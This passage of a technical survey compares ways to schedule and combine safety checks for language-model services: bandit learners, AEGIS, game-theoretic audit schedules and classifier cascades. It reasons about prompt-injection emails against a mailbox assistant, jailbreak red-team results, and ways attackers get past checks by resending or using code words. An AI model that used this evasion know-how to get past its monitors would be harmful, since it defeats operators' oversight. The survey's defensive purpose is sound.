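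Exp3 may well do much better than this in practice. The paper also proves that for any algorithm, some assignment of rewards makes the expected regret at least √(KT)/20. For five checks and 10,000 rounds this is only about 11, far below the bound that Exp3 guarantees. However, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. UCB1's bound grows only with ln n, but it is too loose to be useful when the gap between the best option and the runner-up is tiny. Auer and colleagues attribute the apparent difference between the two kinds of bound to such gaps, because their own result has to cover gaps that shrink as the number of rounds grows.

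A more serious limitation is that regret compares Exp3 only with the best single option. Suppose the attacker sends the mailbox assistant 1,000 tool-misuse emails and then 1,000 hidden attacks. With γ = 0.2, Exp3 soon runs the fast pair about 90% of the time and catches roughly 900 of the first thousand. The fast pair's weight is then so high that the judge's weight takes about 1,000 hidden attacks to catch up, and roughly 900 of those get through. Exp3 catches about 1,000 of the 2,000 attacks. Running either option alone would also have caught 1,000, so the regret is close to zero.

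For this case, Auer and colleagues give a variant of the algorithm that competes with sequences that switch between options, such as "fast pair, then judge". Its regret bound grows with the number of switches and becomes trivial if the ideal sequence switches on nearly every email, as it would against an attacker who alternates. All of these results assume that the rewards are fixed before play begins, so they leave out how an attacker would have reacted to different choices, which policy regret takes into account.

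### Learning a whole order

Exp3 picks one option per email, so a service with room for several checks can treat each feasible set of checks as a single option. Five checks with room for two give ten pairs. If the best pair would catch all of 10,000 attacks, the bound guarantees that Exp3 catches about 8,700. This approach quickly becomes impractical as the number of checks grows.

*An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* (Streeter and Golovin, 2008) assigns a separate learner to each position in the list. The first learner receives a reward when its check detects something, and the second only when its check detects something the first check missed. A near-copy of the first check would therefore receive almost no reward in the second position. Each learner in effect estimates the conditional detection rates that the greedy rule needs, but uses an algorithm that still works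 against an adversary.

Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims (2008) independently developed the same idea for web search in *Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits*. There, each learner chooses the result for one position, and a click takes the place of a detection. In the case of safety checks, suppose the first learner draws the keyword rules and the second draws the classifier. The rules pass the invoice email and the classifier flags it, so the first learner records a zero for the rules and the second records a point for the classifier. On the next email, both learners draw the rules. The service replaces the repeat with another check, and if that check makes a detection, neither learner gets credit because neither chose it.

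This scheme needs only the log that a service already keeps when it stops at the first detection, whereas A-Greedy has to run extra checks on blocked items. The scheme's drawback is that its learners experiment on live traffic.

The learned list catches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed list would catch, minus the regret of the learners for each position. Streeter and Golovin note that improving on the 63% is NP-hard in general, even with complete information. For lists of two, Radlinski and colleagues prove a bound of 75%. In the example with five checks, that bound guarantees catching about 6,000 of the 10,000 attacks with Exp3 at each position, compared with 8,700 when each pair is treated as one option. With 20 checks and room for four, there are 4,845 possible sets, and one learner per position has the better guarantee. If the best set would catch all of a million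 attacks, one learner per position guarantees about 602,000 and one learner over all the sets about 467,000. Most services have a handful of checks and would do better with one learner over all the sets.

Streeter and Golovin also cover a service that runs every check and orders them only to reach a detection sooner. The learned order takes at most four times as long on average as the best fixed order, plus a regret term. For ordering, the main advantage of an adversarial algorithm is that this guarantee holds for any sequence of items fixed in advance. Babu and colleagues' greedy rule has the same factor of four, but its online guarantee requires items to arrive at random from a fixed distribution.

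The algorithm is less suited to checks of unequal length. It divides the budget into units of time and assigns one learner to each unit. If a learner picks a check that takes τ units, the algorithm adds it to the schedule with probability 1/τ, and the reward is the number of new detections per unit of time. Each learner therefore uses one unit on average, so the schedule meets the budget on average but not for every item. This makes it unsuitable for a service with a strict deadline. With units of 1 ms and a budget of 1,500 ms, there would be 1,500 learners. Even if they all chose the judge, about 37% of emails would by chance not get the judge, while others would get it two or more times.

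In their paper's one experiment, Streeter and Golovin used the algorithm to divide running time among programs from a 2007 competition for solving logic problems. Across three categories, the learned schedules solved 603 problems within the time limit. The best single program in each category solved 494 in total, and running all the programs side by side solved 529. But the algorithm was given the results every program would have had on every problem, because there were too few problems for the versions with limited feedback to be effective. A service with rare attacks would also have too few examples to learn from limited feedback, and could get full feedback only by running all its checks on every email.

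Some services require more than one flag before they block. Guillory and Bilmes (2011), in *Online Submodular Set Cover, Ranking, and Repeated Active Learning*, keep the design with one learner per position but minimise the number of checks needed to reach a threshold. They score each check by the share of the remaining gap it closes. If a block takes two flags, the first flag closes half the gap and scores 0.5, and the second closes the rest and scores 1. A learner that counts raw progress instead can put the checks in a very poor order. In one of their examples, with n options, ordering by raw progress takes a number of steps that grows with n, while the best order takes a roughly constant number. A version of their algorithm uses Exp3 and receives only the results of the checks in its own list.

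### AEGIS

Researchers at NVIDIA applied this family of algorithms to language-model safety in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024). They combined several LLMs, which they call experts, trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned three experts: two versions of Meta's Llama Guard and one NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters.

AEGIS uses exponential weights, the older method from which Exp3 descends. In each round it collects a verdict from every expert, draws one expert with probability proportional to its weight, and acts on that expert's verdict. An "oracle" then supplies the correct answer, and AEGIS lowers the weight of each expert that got it wrong. Unlike Exp3, AEGIS doesn't divide by probabilities, because it can check every expert's verdict against the answer.

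Full feedback makes learning much faster. Guillory and Bilmes quote a bound of √(T ln K) for it, which for five options is about 13 extra errors over 100 rounds, compared with 75 for Exp3's bound. But full feedback requires running every check in every round, so AEGIS saves no computation while it learns which check's verdict to trust.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that no service could run every expert, or keep an oracle available, all the time, so they propose alternating between two phases. In the adaptation phase, all the experts run and the oracle gives feedback until the regret stabilises. In the much longer compliance phase, only the best expert runs while a human team monitors its performance. The cycle then repeats. This is sensible for traffic that drifts slowly, but it gives up the benefit of randomising against an attacker. The service runs one fixed check most of the time,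 and the attacker can look for whatever that check misses.

The researchers tested the scheme on prompts from a public moderation dataset, given one at a time, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the oracle. The scheme's performance approached that of the best expert. GPT-4 is an odd choice of oracle, because on a separate test of 100 prompts about severe harms, the paper lists it at 89% accuracy and the three fine-tuned experts at 97% to 100%. A learner corrected by an oracle that is less accurate than its experts will come to favour the experts that share the oracle's mistakes. In practice, the researchers envisage a human compliance team as the oracle, which would be slower and more expensive but would avoid this problem.

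The paper also reports the slowness seen in the two-phase example above. The plain algorithm settles on an early leader and is slow to switch if that expert gets worse. A second version adds a "perturbation" to the weights, which the paper recommends partly because it would make it harder for attackers to identify the expert in use. As printed, however, the formula adds the same amount, about 0.98, to every weight at each update. This helps an expert that has fallen behind to recover, but it adds no randomness beyond the random draw the algorithm already makes.

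The paper tests jailbreaks only on single models. In one test, which used 30 prompts, an attacking LLM searched for wording that would get past a model. Fine-tuning cut the attacker's success rate from 67% to 33% on Llama Guard and from 89% to zero on the NVIDIA model. The researchers did not run these attacks against the adaptive scheme, and they left measuring how well AEGIS reduces attacks to future work. The results show that better experts are harder to fool, but not whether switching among them makes an attack harder.

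### What newer systems learn instead

Interest in defences that learn has grown since then, for good reason. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports adaptive jailbreaks against an AI agent protected by either Llama Guard 3 or SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a memory of risks. It finds that a guard that keeps a fixed attack's success rate near zero fails in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapts to it.

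Most of the newer systems respond by changing what a check can recognise. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) repeatedly retrains its guardrail on new attack scenarios. *LiSA* (2026) keeps the guardrail fixed and builds a memory of policies from the few mistakes that users report. *AGrail* (2025), designed for AI agents, keeps a memory of which safety conditions to verify and refines that set over time. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) comes closest to reacting during an attack. It rewrites each prompt before it reaches the main model, and updates how it rewrites prompts every time an attacker submits another variant.

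These methods can deal with attacks that no existing check catches, whereas a bandit only redistributes effort among the checks it has. If all five checks miss a new kind of attack, every order is equally bad and the bandit's regret is zero.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* takes a useful precaution against the risks of retraining. Each round trains a fresh model from the same starting point on all the data retained so far. Before deciding whether to deploy it, the system measures its performance on the new scenario and the largest drop on any earlier one. If a round goes badly, the operator returns to the previous version and nothing from the bad round remains. Exp3 and AEGIS have no comparable safeguard for their weights, although corruption-robust bandits are designed to tolerate a limited amount of manipulated feedback.

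Other recent systems choose among checks or combine them, but they learn how from examples before deployment. *SafeRoute* (2025) trains a router to send easy inputs to a small safety model and hard ones to a large model. With a router that perfectly identified hard inputs, the large model would need to process only about 5% of one standard test set, and the combination would be more accurate than either model alone. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) runs several detectors and trains a neural network to weight each prediction.

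*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm for a different decision, which is when to stop repeating a query to an LLM. The system sends the same query several times because the LLM's answers vary, and it stops when one answer is far enough ahead. If the budget runs out first, the system passes the case to a more specialised reviewer instead of forcing a verdict. The algorithm assumes that each answer has a fixed probability for a given input, which is reasonable here because the randomness comes from the model and not from an attacker.

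*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies whether text hidden in a web page can make a misbehaving AI agent stop. The researchers used Exp3-IX, a close relative of Exp3, to search for an effective text by testing candidates on a panel of language models. The panel did not include the models in the final evaluation, and the learning ended before that evaluation began.

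## Third view: commit to a randomised schedule, as in auditing and intrusion detection

Exp3 needs many live attacks to learn how often to run each check. Game theorists would instead calculate the best odds before the first attack arrives and then keep to them. An operator can do this if it can estimate how often each check misses each kind of attack and how much each kind is worth to an attacker. Attackers may find out the odds, but they can't predict which check will be drawn next.

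Researchers first applied this idea to guards and patrols. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists airport security, coast guard patrols, and efforts against poaching and illegal fishing among the idea's uses. In computer security, the scarce resource is usually staff time, because automated rules raise far more alerts than staff can investigate. An alert is a detection by a check that takes little staff time, and investigating it works like a second check that takes much more.

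### Stackelberg security games

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender moves first and commits to a probability for each way of using its limited resources. The attacker learns these probabilities and chooses the attack with the highest expected gain, or doesn't attack if none is worthwhile. The defender therefore looks for the probabilities that leave it best off after the attacker responds. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) justifies the assumption that attackers know the probabilities on the grounds that attackers could obtain the same software or use the same algorithm.

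Take the three-check service with its budget of 1,500 ms per email, and leave out the keyword rules. The service has time for the classifier or the judge, but not both. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the classifier missed none of the tool-misuse attacks and 36% of the hidden ones, while the judge missed 21% and 14%. Suppose that a successful attack of either kind is worth one point to the attacker, that a failed one costs nothing, and that the operator loses whatever the attacker gains. If the service runs the judge with probability q, the attacker's expected gain is

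tool-misuse attack: 0.21q

hidden attack: 0.14q + 0.36(1 − q) = 0.36 − 0.22q.

Raising q makes tool misuse more attractive and hidden attacks less so. The attacker will pick whichever has the higher gain, so the operator does best by making the two gains equal. That gives 0.43q = 0.36, or q ≈ 0.84.

| Share of emails that go to the judge | Tool-misuse attacks missed | Hidden attacks missed | Success rate of the attacker's better option |
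|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 11% | 25% | 25% |
| 84% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 100% | 21% | 14% | 21% |

The best schedule improves on the judge alone by only about three percentage points, because the judge is the stronger check overall. Choosing between the two checks with a fair coin is worse than always using the judge. Randomising helps only with the right odds, which depend on what attackers want. If a successful tool-misuse attack is worth two points to the attacker instead of one, its expected gain becomes 0.42q and the best q drops to 56%. The attacker then expects 0.24 points per attack, compared with 0.36 if the service always runs the classifier and 0.42 if it always runs the judge.

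With more checks and more kinds of attack, a computer can solve the same problem as a linear program. It looks for probabilities p(o), one for each option o, that add up to 1 and make v as small as possible, subject to

sum over o of p(o) × gain(a, o) ≤ v for every attack a.

Here gain(a, o) is the attacker's expected gain from attack a when the defender uses option o. The attacker's average gain is at most v, whichever attack it chooses.

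The example is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, by Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, notes that in such games the defender's best commitment is also its best choice when both sides move at the same time. Announcing the odds therefore neither helps nor hurts the defender. It can help when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, as when drivers slow down because they know the police check speeds often.

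### Ordering alerts under an audit budget

Hospitals give their staff broad access to patient records and check afterwards for employees who have looked up, for example, a relative or neighbour. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts. Yan and colleagues designed an audit schedule that sets a fixed limit on how much of the budget each type of alert can use. The auditors put the types in a random order, then work through each one until they reach its limit or run out of alerts. They stop when the budget is gone.

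One of their artificial examples has four types of alert, about 19 alerts in an average period, and time to audit six. The best schedule audits at most two alerts of each type. Six audits cover three types, so the random order mostly determines which type is skipped.

| Alert type | Attacker's gain if not caught | Average number of alerts | How often the schedule skips the type | Approximate chance of auditing a given alert |
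|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 6 | 16% | 28% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 5 | 23% | 31% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4 | 33% | 34% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4 | 27% | 36% |

The last column, which follows from the other figures when alert numbers are average, rises with the attacker's gain. As in the two-check example, the schedule makes the attacks about equally attractive. It can skip the most valuable type on more than a quarter of draws because there are so few alerts of that type. Two audits cover half of them, but only a third of type 1 alerts.

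For a realistic test, Yan and colleagues used 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's logs from 2017 and seven types of alert, such as an employee and a patient with the same surname or address. These types produced about 420 alerts on an average day, and the budget ranged from 10 to 100 audits. The simulated attackers were 50 employees who knew the schedule and chose their best option, which was either to open the record of one of 50 patients or to do nothing. They lost 1 point for attacking and another 15 if caught, and gained 10 to 27 if they succeeded, depending on the type of alert.

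The researchers compared their game-theoretic schedule with three others. One used the same limits but ordered the alert types uniformly at random, another set the limits at random and then optimised the order, and the third always audited the most harmful types first. The game-theoretic schedule clearly did best. Auditing the most harmful types first usually did very badly, because employees could predict which types the auditors would never reach. Tests on 1,000 credit card applications, with five alert types and budgets from 10 to 250, gave a similar ranking.

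With 90 or more audits a day, the hospital schedule deterred every simulated employee. This result relies heavily on the punishment. If P is the chance of getting caught, an attack worth 27 points stops paying when

27(1 − P) − 15P − 1 ≤ 0,

which means that P must be at least 62%. For an attack worth 10 points, the figure is 36%. Without the 15-point penalty, the auditors would have to catch 96% and 90% of these attacks. Even with the penalty, the result is surprising, since 90 audits cover only about a fifth of an average day's alerts. It probably depends on which types of alert the 50 sampled employees were able to set off.

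Laszka and colleagues studied an earlier version of the problem, without limits for each type. Their attacker also knows the schedule and picks the best response. An attack may set off several alerts, and investigating any one of them exposes it. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, partly because the number of possible orders grows quickly. Their method starts with a few orders, solves the linear program for those, adds an order that would improve the solution, and repeats. In artificial games with seven types and time for 35 investigations, it took less than 17 seconds, while a program that considered every order took more than nine minutes. The defender's losses were nearly the same with both.

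They also used five days of Vanderbilt's logs, restricted to three departments and 12 patients so they could calculate the exact optimum. The restricted data had about 20,600 false alerts a day, and budgets ran up to about 12,000 investigations. The fast method again came very close to the optimum. But they compared it only with the optimum, so the study supports the claim that such schedules are practical to compute but does not show how much better they are than a simple priority list.

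Schlenker and colleagues did compare their schedule with simpler ones. They modelled a US Air Force cyber defence unit that must assign alerts to analysts who work at different speeds. The budget is the analysts' time, and the attacker knows the assignment probabilities. In simulations with 20 computer systems, ten analysts and four types of alert, the average loss was 7.52 with the game-theoretic schedule, 9.09 when analysts took the highest-priority alerts first, and 9.65 when they took alerts at random. Both simple methods protected some systems too much and others too little. Random assignment did worst here, unlike in the hospital test, where the predictable order did worst.

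### Attackers who plan ahead

Yan and colleagues treat each attack as a single event, whereas *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models a contest over many periods. Both sides have a budget in each period. The attacker sees which alerts are waiting, which ones the defender has investigated before, and the probabilities behind the defender's next choice. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting.

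This game has too many possible strategies to list, so the researchers build up a small collection of them by alternating best responses:

1. Start with a few simple strategies for each side.
2. Use a linear program to find each side's best random mix of the strategies collected so far.
3. Train a neural network for each side to find the best response to the other side's mix.
4. Add the two new strategies to the collection and return to step 2, until neither side can improve noticeably.

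In their experiments, this took fewer than 15 rounds. The defender ends up choosing at random among strategies that respond to the alerts currently waiting, whereas Yan and colleagues' auditors draw from a fixed list of orderings.

The first test ran Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system, on recorded network traffic that included seven kinds of attack. The researchers scaled up the false alerts to imitate a larger network, which gave about 92,000 per half-hour period. In one set of runs, the defender could investigate 1,000 alerts, or about 1%. The attacker usually had 120 minutes of effort, enough for one attempt to guess passwords by brute force or two attacks that took less effort. The learned schedule did about 50% better than dividing the investigations evenly among the types of alert. An even division did much better than following Suricata's own priorities, under which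 investigators always check the same types first.

The second test used credit card fraud, with about 96 false alerts per period and a usual budget of 20 investigations. The attack budget was 2 units, and each kind of fraud required 1 to 3 units. The new schedule typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Two of the alternatives, GAIN and RIO, were older game-theoretic methods whose descriptions match those of Laszka and colleagues and of Yan and colleagues. Both sometimes did worse than an even division because they plan for one period at a time. A schedule that is optimal in one model of the attacker can evidently do poorly in a slightly different one.

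*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) kept the same game but used another learning algorithm in step 3, and reports losses up to 30% lower than with Tong and colleagues' algorithm. That is encouraging for the method, but it also suggests that the earlier schedules were some way from the best possible. The bound v from the linear program covers only the attacks in the collection, so the schedule may have no defence against a strong attack that the neural network fails to find.

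### When the defender doesn't know the payoffs

All these calculations need numbers that a real operator may not have. Yan and colleagues describe their own payoffs as ad hoc and would leave the choice to experts in practice. Different payoffs can change the schedule a lot. In the two-check example, doubling the value of tool misuse cut the judge's share of the emails from 84% to 56%.

How often each check misses an attack and what each attack is worth are separate unknowns. *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi, 2025) deals with the first. A defender chooses which way to point each of several sensors while an intruder chooses a path across a map, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The defender has no fixed budget, but each direction has a known cost. The defender doesn't know the probability that a sensor will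 detect an intruder within its view. After each round, the defender updates its estimates, solves the game again as if they were correct, and draws the next set of directions.

Unlike the bandit papers, Bhargav and colleagues measure regret by comparing the defender's losses with the value of the game, which is the average loss if both sides play perfectly. When all sensors are equally reliable, this regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. In a simulation of 1,000 rounds with ten sensor schedules, 20 paths and a true detection rate of 80%, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. It was higher against an intruder who played perfectly than against one who chose paths at random. The simulation did not include a competing learning method.

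The game is hard to solve because eight sensors with four directions each have 65,536 joint settings. The researchers adapted an exponential-weights method to keep weights for each sensor's four directions rather than for every joint setting, which cut the running time from 365 seconds to 12. This shortcut works because the sensors miss independently, so their miss probabilities multiply. Safety checks often miss the same attacks, so the shortcut would be unreliable for them.

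The learning method also relies on feedback that a safety service doesn't get. After every round, the defender finds out which path the intruder took, even if no sensor detected anything. For the mailbox assistant, the service would have to find out after each email whether it was an attack and, if so, what kind, but the log doesn't record this.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2023) study the second unknown, the attacker's aims, in *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions*. Their defender has a list of possible attackers with different goals and doesn't know which one it faces. For each possible attacker, they calculate how far a given sensor placement falls short of the best one against that attacker. They then pick the placement whose largest shortfall is smallest. In a test on an eight-by-eight grid with two sensors and two possible attackers, that placement's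 largest shortfall was 0.48. Planning for one attacker and meeting the other gave a shortfall of 0.89 or 1.49, depending on which attacker the defender had planned for. The sensors don't move, so the study doesn't involve random schedules, but the same reasoning applies to them.

Suppose the mailbox operator doesn't know whether tool misuse is worth one point or two. Planning for one point when the truth is two increases the loss per attack by 0.12 points compared with the best schedule, and the opposite mistake increases it by 0.06. Sending 66% of the emails to the judge limits the increase to 0.04 in either case. Knowing the exact payoffs is therefore less important if the operator can list the plausible ones, but a kind of attack that nobody listed is still a problem.

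### When attackers don't respond optimally

All these studies use simulated attackers, most of which follow the best response that the model calculates. Real attackers may misjudge the odds, copy an attack from a forum or never look at the defence.

In a zero-sum game this can't raise the defender's losses above v, because v is the most that any attack on the list can gain. But the schedule gives up the chance to exploit predictable attackers. If every attacker of the mailbox assistant sent hidden attacks out of habit, the judge alone would miss 14% of them, while the 84% schedule would miss about 18%. An operator who was sure of this habit would do better to run the judge alone, although attackers might then change their behaviour.

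Tong and colleagues measured this trade-off in the fraud test. Against an attacker who tried the most damaging frauds first, RIO did 8% better than their schedule with a small defence budget and 13% better with a large one. But with the large budget, an attacker who planned carefully could raise RIO's losses by nearly 18%. In the Suricata test, their schedule did best even against attackers who didn't plan. When the defender misjudged the attacker's budget, the schedule's losses rose by only about 5% in the Suricata test and by less than 10% in the fraud test.

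The protection is weaker when the game isn't zero-sum. For example, stealing an invoice might be worth little to the attacker but be very damaging to the company. A schedule that relies on attackers preferring other targets could fail badly against an attacker who steals invoices anyway.

### When failed attempts are free

A hospital employee caught looking through a neighbour's records may lose their job. Someone whose prompt gets blocked can usually try again a moment later. If a schedule misses an attack with probability m, and the attacker makes n independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

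1 − (1 − m)^n.

With a miss rate of 20%, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. To keep that probability to 20%, the service would need a miss rate of about 2% per try, far lower than that of any schedule for the mailbox assistant.

A random schedule can let an attacker succeed by resending the same email. If the judge would always flag a hidden attack and the classifier would always pass it, a service that always runs the judge blocks every copy. Under the schedule that runs the judge 84% of the time, each copy has a 16% chance of going to the classifier, so an attacker who sends the email ten times unchanged has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. However, always running the judge lets through every copy of an email that the judge misses.

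One remedy is to remember earlier attempts. After detecting an attack, the service could run both checks on anything similar or from the same sender, although this takes slightly longer than the budget allows. If the two checks together would catch the attack, only the first try has a real chance, and the attacker's overall success rate stays at 20%. If false positives are rare, the extra delay affects only a small share of traffic. The hard part is recognising that a reworded attack from a new address comes from the same person.

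Closing accounts would bring back some of the hospital's deterrence. Suppose the service closes an account at the first detection and each attack gets through 20% of the time. An account then yields 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 0.25 successful attacks on average, so the attacker uses up four accounts for each success. Attacking is no longer worthwhile once a new account costs more than a quarter of what a success is worth. If accounts are free, closing them achieves little by itself.

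Such a strict rule would also penalise innocent users. If 1% of harmless messages trigger a detection, a customer who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of losing the account. Closing the account only after a third detection is fairer, but it raises the attacker's chance of at least one success per account from 20% to 49%. For prompt injection, there may be no account to close, because whoever sends the invoice email is not a customer of the assistant and can easily get another email address.

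The service can also review items after letting them through. In Tong and colleagues' model, old alerts remain available for investigation, although an attack counts as a success if the defender doesn't investigate any of its alerts in the same period. The mailbox assistant's 1,500 ms budget limits how long a user waits, so the service could let through an email that the classifier passes and run the judge on it a few seconds later. If the judge then flags the email, the invoices may already be gone, but the service can warn the user and block further copies of it.

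Reviewing everything this way takes as much computing as running both checks on every email. A service that is short of money could review a random 10% instead. An attack that always gets past the first check but fails the review would succeed about ten times, on average, before the service found it. That may be acceptable for spam or for payments that a bank can reverse, but a service can't take back dangerous instructions once a user has read them.

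## Fourth view: set the rule from labelled tests, as language-model monitoring mostly does

The 84% schedule for the mailbox assistant used miss rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on attacks they had labelled themselves. Most published systems for monitoring language models also rely on labelled tests, but without solving a game. Their developers run the checks on examples whose correct answers they know, choose an order and thresholds that do well, and keep that rule until the next test, regardless of what the checks detect in live use.

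### What labelled examples add

The mailbox assistant's log has no verdicts from checks that didn't run, and it doesn't show which emails that passed were attacks. A labelled test provides both kinds of information. Nobody is waiting for the answer, so the operator can run every check on every example and count misses and false positives as well as catches. This is how Majhi and colleagues found that GuardChain's classifier had released 72% of a set of attacks with high confidence. Those attacks would have looked like ordinary traffic in a live log.

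Testing is also quick. Running a 1,500 ms judge on 400 examples takes ten minutes, whereas at a 3% block rate A-Greedy would need about 3.4 million emails to fill its window. Attackers can't change the results by sending decoys, because the operator chooses the examples. AEGIS also learns from correct answers, but it has to get them from an oracle while the service is running.

A test doesn't show how common each kind of attack will be. Suppose the service can run only the classifier or the judge, and that a share s of attacks are tool misuse and the rest are hidden attacks. At the miss rates given earlier, the classifier misses 0.36(1 − s) of all attacks and the judge misses 0.21s + 0.14(1 − s). The judge misses fewer attacks when s is below about 51%. Tool misuse makes up only 22% of these two kinds in Zhang and colleagues' test, because they deliberately included many hidden attacks. An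 operator has to learn the real mix from another source, or use a schedule that does equally well against both kinds.

The labels also need to be independent of the checks. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) compared 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter settings, using 50 prompts for each of three kinds of traffic. The same classifier blocked harmful answers and graded the answers that got through, so, as Abdulkadir acknowledges, the filter and the grades share any blind spots it has.

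### Parallel checks, cascades and routers

Running every check in parallel costs the most, but the service then needs the test only to decide how to combine the verdicts. Blocking whatever any check flags works badly when some checks are weak. At the false positive rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for the rules, the classifier and the judge, a service that did this would block about 52% of their harmless items if the errors were independent.

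In a fixed cascade such as GuardChain, a costly check sees only what a cheap one escalates. If the cheap check costs c₁ per item, the costly one costs c₂, and a share e of items is escalated, the average cost per item is

c₁ + e × c₂.

The developers choose e by setting the cheap check's threshold on labelled examples. Every item then faces the same thresholds.

A trained router, such as SCOUT or SafeRoute, instead chooses which checks to run on each item. It can use checks with different strengths, but it needs labelled examples for its own training as well as for the checks.

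### Cascades at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first system of this kind ran one classifier on every user prompt and another on every model answer. The company trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues redesigned the system in three steps.

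The researchers tested each version with red-teamers, people who try to break a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers looked for a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an approach as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

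| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

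The second system reads the answer together with the prompt. This helps when an attacker tells the model in the prompt to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, because the answer looks harmless by itself. Reading both made the system harder to break but 50% more expensive.

The third system is a cascade in which a small classifier screens all traffic and escalates about 10% of it to a large one. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, so the cascade uses on average about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so a further large saving had to come from this first stage.

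The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, so compute fell from 0.43 to about 0.055 of the large classifier's, roughly an eightfold reduction. Not all of the reductions in the table come from cascading, since switching to a newer large classifier cut compute threefold by itself.

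For the two-classifier cascade, the researchers set the small classifier's threshold so that it escalated the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. They set the large classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations if run alone. A first stage can be this sensitive because its flags don't block anything. When Anthropic ran the probe version in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

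There is less evidence on security than on cost. The 198,000 attempts turned up one vulnerability, compared with an expected 1.7 at the two-classifier cascade's rate and 3.7 at the first system's rate. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the probe made the system safer. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most questions in a domain) for the two-classifier cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

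*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. As in GuardChain, the first check, here a probe, has two thresholds, and only requests that score between them go to a second check, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Flash handling about 8% of requests, the cascade had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, although the error bars are wide. The paper also reports a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

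The thresholds depend on how the developers weigh mistakes. Here, a false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, so a company more worried about misses would get different thresholds from the same data.

### How SCOUT chooses checks

SCOUT has seven fast checks and a GPT-4o judge. It handles an item in five steps:

1. Before deployment, run every check on 400 labelled examples and record its verdicts and running times.
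2. When a new item arrives, find the ten examples most like it in the type of attack, the way it is hidden and the kind of document. Ignore the topic.
3. Give a small language model the new item and the records for the five nearest examples. For each check, the model predicts whether its verdict will be right and how long it will take.
4. Drop the fast checks that the model expects to be wrong. Run the rest in parallel and let them vote, weighting each by 0.6 × its accuracy on the ten similar examples + 0.4 × its accuracy on all 400.
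5. If at least 87.5% of the weight agrees, accept the result. Otherwise call the judge, unless the model expects the judge to be wrong, in which case the vote stands.

If no fast check survives step 4, the judge decides.

Suppose that only the classifier and the keyword rules remain for the invoice email. The classifier was right on nine of the ten similar examples and on 80% of all examples, so its weight is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. The rules were right on five of the ten and on 60% overall, which gives 0.54. The classifier flags the email and the rules pass it, so 61% of the weight favours blocking, and SCOUT checks whether to call the judge. The judge would wrongly pass the email. If the small model predicts this, SCOUT keeps the result of the vote and the service blocks the email.

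The 87.5% threshold is strict. If all seven fast checks vote with equal weight, one dissenting vote is enough to trigger the judge, because six out of seven is 85.7%.

The table compares SCOUT with simpler rules and with altered versions of itself.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless items passed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on every item | 11.8% | 97.9% | 656 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 92.8% | 395 s |
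| SCOUT, ignoring similar examples when weighting votes | 7.1% | 92.8% | 416 s |
| SCOUT, with equal votes | 7.8% | 93.3% | 516 s |
| Cascade without the small model's predictions | 9.0% | 93.3% | 463 s |
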